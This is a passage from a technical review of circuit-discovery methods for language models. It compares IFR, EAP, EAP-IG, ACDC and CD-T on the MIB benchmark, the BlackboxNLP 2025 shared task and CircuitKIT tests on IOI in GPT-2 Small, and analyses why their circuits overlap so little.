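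IFR may also score worse because it doesn't use the altered prompts that the test uses for ablation. Mueller and colleagues also ran EAP with average activations in place of the altered prompts, and its average CMD rose from 0.08 to 0.19. If not using the altered prompts raises IFR's CMD by about as much, this accounts for only a fifth of the gap between IFR and EAP.

MIB's version of IFR also differs from the original. Ferrando and Voita split each head's output by the token it came from, while Mueller and colleagues compared the whole output of a component with the whole input of a later one. The importances of all edges into a component add up to 1, so they can't be compared with those of edges into other components. Mueller and colleagues therefore built IFR's circuits step by step, starting at the output and repeatedly adding the highest-scoring edge that leads into the circuit. Like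 the original threshold, this search can admit edges that matter only to a minor component.

### A circuit known in advance

Mueller and colleagues trained a small transformer, with 6 layers of 4 heads each, to do IOI using a simplified version of the IOI circuit. Because they know which edges belong to this circuit, they could calculate how well each method ranks them.

IFR's AUC of 0.71 matches EAP-IG's and is close to those of EAP (0.73) and UGS (0.74). These differences are too small to matter, because chance alone can shift an AUC by several hundredths. Random scores should average 0.5, but the three random runs averaged 0.44. The highest AUC was 0.81, for a variant of EAP-IG that averages gradients over changes in each layer's activations rather than in the input.

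IFR may have done poorly elsewhere mainly because it selected generic components, which would also explain its good result here. A model trained only on IOI sentences probably develops few components for general text prediction, so IFR has fewer of them to select. If this is right, IFR can trace how information reaches a prediction, but in an ordinary language model much of that information is unrelated to the task. One artificial model is not enough to confirm this.

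Exact edge patching scored 0.28 on the known circuit, which is worse than chance, and on Qwen-2.5 it did much worse than EAP, even though EAP only estimates the same effects. Mueller and colleagues suggest this may be because they ran exact patching on fewer examples to save time. They also point to the general weakness of testing edges one at a time, which RelP shares.

Mueller and colleagues did not test CD-T, RelP or ACC++. MIB would put CD-T at a disadvantage because MIB counts a component as all of its outgoing edges, which makes circuits of whole heads large. Attribution patching shows a similar effect on IOI in GPT-2 Small, where its CMD was 0.03 when it scored edges and 0.38 when it scored the individual entries of each component's output.

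### The 2025 shared task

Later in 2025, BlackboxNLP, a workshop on interpreting language models, invited researchers to submit new methods to MIB. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025) report in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* that three teams entered eight methods for finding circuits. All three teams relied on interventions, gradient estimates of their effects, or learned masks.

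Mondorf, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, averaged the edge scores of EAP and two versions of EAP-IG. They also used EAP-IG's scores as the starting point for edge pruning, which then learns a better mask. Their best entry averaged all four sets of scores. Across the three combinations of task and model they tested, it raised the average CPR from EAP-IG's 1.59 to 1.83, the best overall result on the leaderboard at the time. The average CMD stayed at 0.03, so the circuits performed the task better but did not match the model more closely. On IOI in GPT-2 Small, where CPR rose from 1.89 to 2.43, the gain probably comes from leaving out more of the components that lower the right answer's score.

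Mondorf and colleagues also tried adding IFR to their combination of methods. They had to rescale the other methods' scores so that the scores of the edges into each component added up to 1, as IFR's do. The results were "clearly weaker" than those of EAP-IG alone, so they dropped IFR. This agrees with MIB's results but is not fully independent evidence, because IFR's scores had the same form as in MIB and the circuits needed the same step-by-step search.

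Another team improved how edges were chosen after scoring. According to Arad and colleagues, it recalculated EAP-IG's scores on different samples of the training data and discarded edges whose scores changed sign. It also reserved part of each circuit for edges with positive scores. This method had some of the lowest CMD scores, such as 0.01 on IOI in Qwen-2.5, but its CMD on multiple-choice questions in Llama 3.1 was 0.45, compared with 0.14 for EAP-IG. The third team scored whole paths from input to output. Its CMD on IOI was 0.02 in GPT-2 Small and 0.57 in Qwen-2.5, so a method that works well on GPT-2 Small can fail on another small model.

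Arad and colleagues found that the best method depended on the score. They didn't compare running times, so the shared task doesn't show whether the gains are worth the extra computation. The leaderboard remains open to new methods.

### CD-T's conflicting results

Seth and colleagues built CD-T into CircuitKIT, a software library for finding and testing circuits. They compared it with five other methods on IOI in GPT-2 Small, using 256 examples to find the circuits, another 256 to test them, and one random seed. The five include EAP-GP, a variant of EAP-IG that follows a curved path adapted to the model, and IBCircuit, which learns a mask from ordinary prompts alone.

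Seth and colleagues tested each circuit in two ways. The patching score measures faithfulness when everything outside the circuit takes its values from the altered prompt, and the ablation score measures it when those values are set to zero. They also compared each method's 15 highest-ranked nodes with a list of 15 heads from the manual circuit. The times include the testing.

| Method | Patching score | Ablation score | Reference heads in top 15 | Jaccard overlap | Time (seconds) |
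|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 1.000 | 0.883 | 9 | 0.43 | 66 |
| EAP-IG | 1.000 | 0.698 | 9 | 0.43 | 87 |
| EAP-GP | 1.000 | 0.217 | 10 | 0.50 | 140 |
| ACDC | 0.208 | 0.039 | 2 | 0.07 | 3,322 |
| IBCircuit | 0.490 | 0.709 | 5 | 0.20 | 63 |
| CD-T | 0.894 | 1.000 | 0 | 0.00 | 25 |

CD-T was the fastest method and had the highest ablation score, but it found none of the 15 reference heads. Seth and colleagues describe its circuit as faithful but different from the one in the literature. The absence of all 15 heads is hard to reconcile with Hsu and colleagues' reports that CD-T had an average AUC of 97% and found all three name movers in its first round.

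ACDC's results show that the table can misrepresent a method. In Conmy and colleagues' eight-minute run, ACDC found nine heads, all of them in the manual circuit. In Seth and colleagues' comparison, its top 15 nodes include only two reference heads, along with every head in layer 10. Seth and colleagues attribute ACDC's low scores to having to convert its output, a set of edges whose size varies, into a ranking of nodes with a fixed number kept. The inclusion of all the layer 10 heads looks like a by-product of that conversion. CD-T's result could also reflect how Seth and colleagues ran the method more than the method itself.

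### Why CD-T shares no heads with the reference

Most of the discrepancy comes from the MLPs. CD-T's top 15 components included all 12 of GPT-2 Small's MLPs, which left only three places for heads. The reference contains only heads, so the overlap could not have exceeded 3/27, or 0.11. Three heads picked at random would miss all 15 reference heads 72% of the time.

Hsu and colleagues ranked only heads and left all the MLPs in place, so their AUC measures only how well CD-T separates reference heads from other heads. The two results don't strictly contradict each other. If CD-T ranked three wrong heads first, then all 15 reference heads, then the other 126, only 45 of the 1,935 pairs of a reference head and another head would be in the wrong order, and the AUC would still be 0.977. To compare the studies properly, Seth and colleagues would have to remove the MLPs from CD-T's ranking and calculate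 the AUC for the remaining heads.

The model can't do IOI without most of its MLPs, so it is reasonable to include them. But a ranking that puts all 12 near the top doesn't show which of them do anything specific to IOI. The ranking may only reflect size, because an MLP tends to write a larger vector than a single head. Hsu and colleagues expressed each head's score relative to the average in its layer, but that adjustment doesn't carry over easily to MLPs because each layer has only one.

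The MLPs don't explain everything. If CD-T had ranked the heads as it did in the original study, the three heads in its top 15 should have included at least one name mover. At least three other differences could have contributed:

- The reference is shorter. It has 15 of the manual circuit's 26 heads, so a head can count as wrong here and still belong to the manual circuit. The classes that Seth and colleagues list don't include the negative name movers, which CD-T ranked highly in the original study.
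- The starting point may differ. Hsu and colleagues subtracted each head's average over sentences with three different names, which isolates the effect of the repeated name. Seth and colleagues describe CD-T as needing only ordinary prompts and don't state what they subtracted. If they subtracted nothing, components that contribute to any prediction would also have scored highly.
- The program is new. Seth and colleagues describe scoring each component by its contribution to the prediction, and they don't mention the later rounds of search or the pruning by ablation. In the original study, CD-T found the S-inhibition heads only after making the name movers its targets.

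CD-T's running time also suggests that the comparison used a shortened version of the method. CD-T took less than half as long as EAP, even though its full search needs several hundred passes per prompt and EAP needs only three.

### How demanding was the ablation test?

The overlap score uses each method's top 15 nodes, but the faithfulness scores almost certainly come from much larger circuits. Seth and colleagues report a "sparsity" of 0.3 for this test but not the number of nodes they kept. At the same setting in Llama-3.2-1B, they kept 371 of 528 nodes, or 70%. The same share of GPT-2 Small's 156 nodes would be about 109.

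The paper prints a summary of one EAP-IG run on the same model and task, which gives a smaller circuit size of 46, or about 30% of the nodes. EAP-IG scored higher in the comparison (1.000 on patching and 0.698 on ablation) than in that run (0.970 and 0.332), which suggests that the circuits in the comparison were larger.

If CD-T's circuit had 109 nodes, it contained all 12 MLPs and 97 of the 144 heads. A random set of 97 heads would include about 10 of the 15 reference heads, so CD-T's circuit may well have contained most of them. The comparison shows that CD-T ranked the reference heads below the MLPs and at least three other heads, and that GPT-2 Small still worked after losing about a third of its heads. It doesn't show that the model can do IOI without the reference heads.

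Such large circuits also make the test fairly easy to pass. A random circuit of the same size scored about half as well as EAP-IG's. Hsu and colleagues' test was much harder because they evaluated a far smaller IOI circuit, even with all the MLPs left in place.

CD-T's perfect ablation score may also not mean that its circuit matches the model exactly. Several scores in Seth and colleagues' tables are exactly 1.000 and none is higher, although a circuit that leaves out opposing heads can easily score above 1. The program may cap scores at 1, in which case CD-T's circuit could have scored higher than the full model.

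### CD-T as a guide to pruning

Seth and colleagues also tested whether the methods can identify components a model doesn't need. They removed the lowest-scoring 30% of components from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and measured its accuracy on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short texts. Before pruning, the model answered 75.5% correctly.

With CD-T's scores, the model kept 50.2% of that accuracy, slightly less than with random scores (51.9%). It kept 98.6% with IBCircuit, 92.7% with EAP-GP and 86.6% with EAP. After pruning with CD-T, the model answered about 38% of the questions correctly. Guessing would give about 50%, so the pruned model probably gave the same answer to nearly every question.

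The pruned model was also poor at predicting ordinary text. Its perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rose from 11 to 1,407. Random pruning raised perplexity to about 340,000, so CD-T's scores did contain some information about which components matter.

CD-T clearly failed as a pruning tool here, but this is only weak evidence about its circuits. EAP-IG kept only 57.1% of the accuracy, even though its circuits do well in most other tests. Across ten methods of choosing components, the methods with higher patching scores tended to keep *less* accuracy after pruning (rank correlation −0.78). Pruning also removes components permanently, so it damages what the model needs to read the question as well as the mechanism that answers it.

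The program may also be part of the problem. Llama models rotate queries and keys to encode position and have gates in their MLPs. Seth and colleagues write that their version of CD-T handles both only approximately. GPT-2 has neither, so these approximations can't explain the results on IOI. The pruning experiment used one seed, and the figures are for one model and task, though Seth and colleagues report a similar overall pattern on a second model and a second task.

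### When does low overlap mean a different mechanism?

Two methods could find circuits with few components in common even if the model had only one way of doing the task. Bayat Makou and colleagues show how to test whether it has more than one, although they don't include a decomposition method. They study the copying task on which ACDC found different edges for common and rare words.

They started by comparing circuits found by the same method. In Pythia-1.4B, only 21% to 27% of the edges appeared in all three circuits that ACDC found from different samples of the same kind of prompt. Yet each circuit did about as well on the other samples' test prompts as on its own. Low overlap between two methods is therefore surprising only if it is well below the overlap between repeated runs of one method. Seth and colleagues found that EAP-IG's IOI circuits in GPT-2 Small had an average Jaccard overlap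 of 0.80 between runs, compared with the 0.54 expected for random circuits that keep 70% of the nodes. They don't report the overlap between runs for CD-T.

Bayat Makou and colleagues then tested what the differing edges do. They took the edges shared by all conditions and added those that ACDC had found for only one condition, such as rare words. If the added edges performed a special function for that condition, they should have helped mainly with it. In Pythia-1.4B, they raised accuracy by 76 percentage points on their own condition and 73 points on the others. Across the five models, the gain on other conditions was 81% to 97% of the gain on the edges' own condition.

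The researchers also swapped activations between prompts with common words and prompts with rare words. In all but the smallest model, the output followed the inserted activation at least 94% of the time, so these models represent the answer in a form that is interchangeable between the two kinds of prompt.

This negative result is convincing only if the tests can detect a real difference. Bayat Makou and colleagues therefore trained small transformers on a task with two rules, where one cue calls for copying from the prompt and another calls for ignoring the prompt and giving a memorised answer. In six of these models, ablation had confirmed that the two rules use different components, and the analysis found differences in both the edges and their function. The tests can still miss very small effects, and they can't detect differences inside a component, such as the signals in IOI that Franco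 and colleagues found vary with the order of the names.

Low overlap can also mean that one of the circuits performs the task poorly. On the copying task, the overlap between ACDC's and EAP-IG's circuits was 0.28 to 0.60. In the four larger models, ACDC's circuits got 88% to 96% of the prompts right, while EAP-IG circuits of the same size got 2% to 15%. EAP-IG needed two to five times as many edges to get about half the prompts right. Bayat Makou and colleagues suggest that ranking edges separately can select edges that don't connect into a working circuit.

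EAP-IG's poor result here is consistent with its success in MIB. ACDC's circuits on the copying task contained only about 3% to 12% of the edges in these models, and circuits of that size have little weight in MIB's scores. The copying task also requires the right word to score higher than every other word in the vocabulary, while MIB compares the right answer with only one alternative. EAP-IG may therefore be best at finding circuits of moderate size and poor at finding very small ones, at least on this task.

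Testing whole components can hide such failures. In Pythia-1.4B, Bayat Makou and colleagues measured 12% accuracy when they kept only the edges shared by all conditions, and about 97% when they kept every outgoing edge of the same components. Seth and colleagues tested circuits made of whole components, so their scores for CD-T could be high even if CD-T had missed many important connections.

CD-T's lack of overlap is still a concern, because ACDC's circuits on the copying task differed but shared a large core, and their overlap never came close to zero. A more direct test would be to remove the 15 reference heads from CD-T's full circuit and rerun it on IOI. If the circuit still worked, GPT-2 Small would have a route to the answer that doesn't need those heads. If it failed, the circuit would depend on the known mechanism, and CD-T would have ranked those heads too low.
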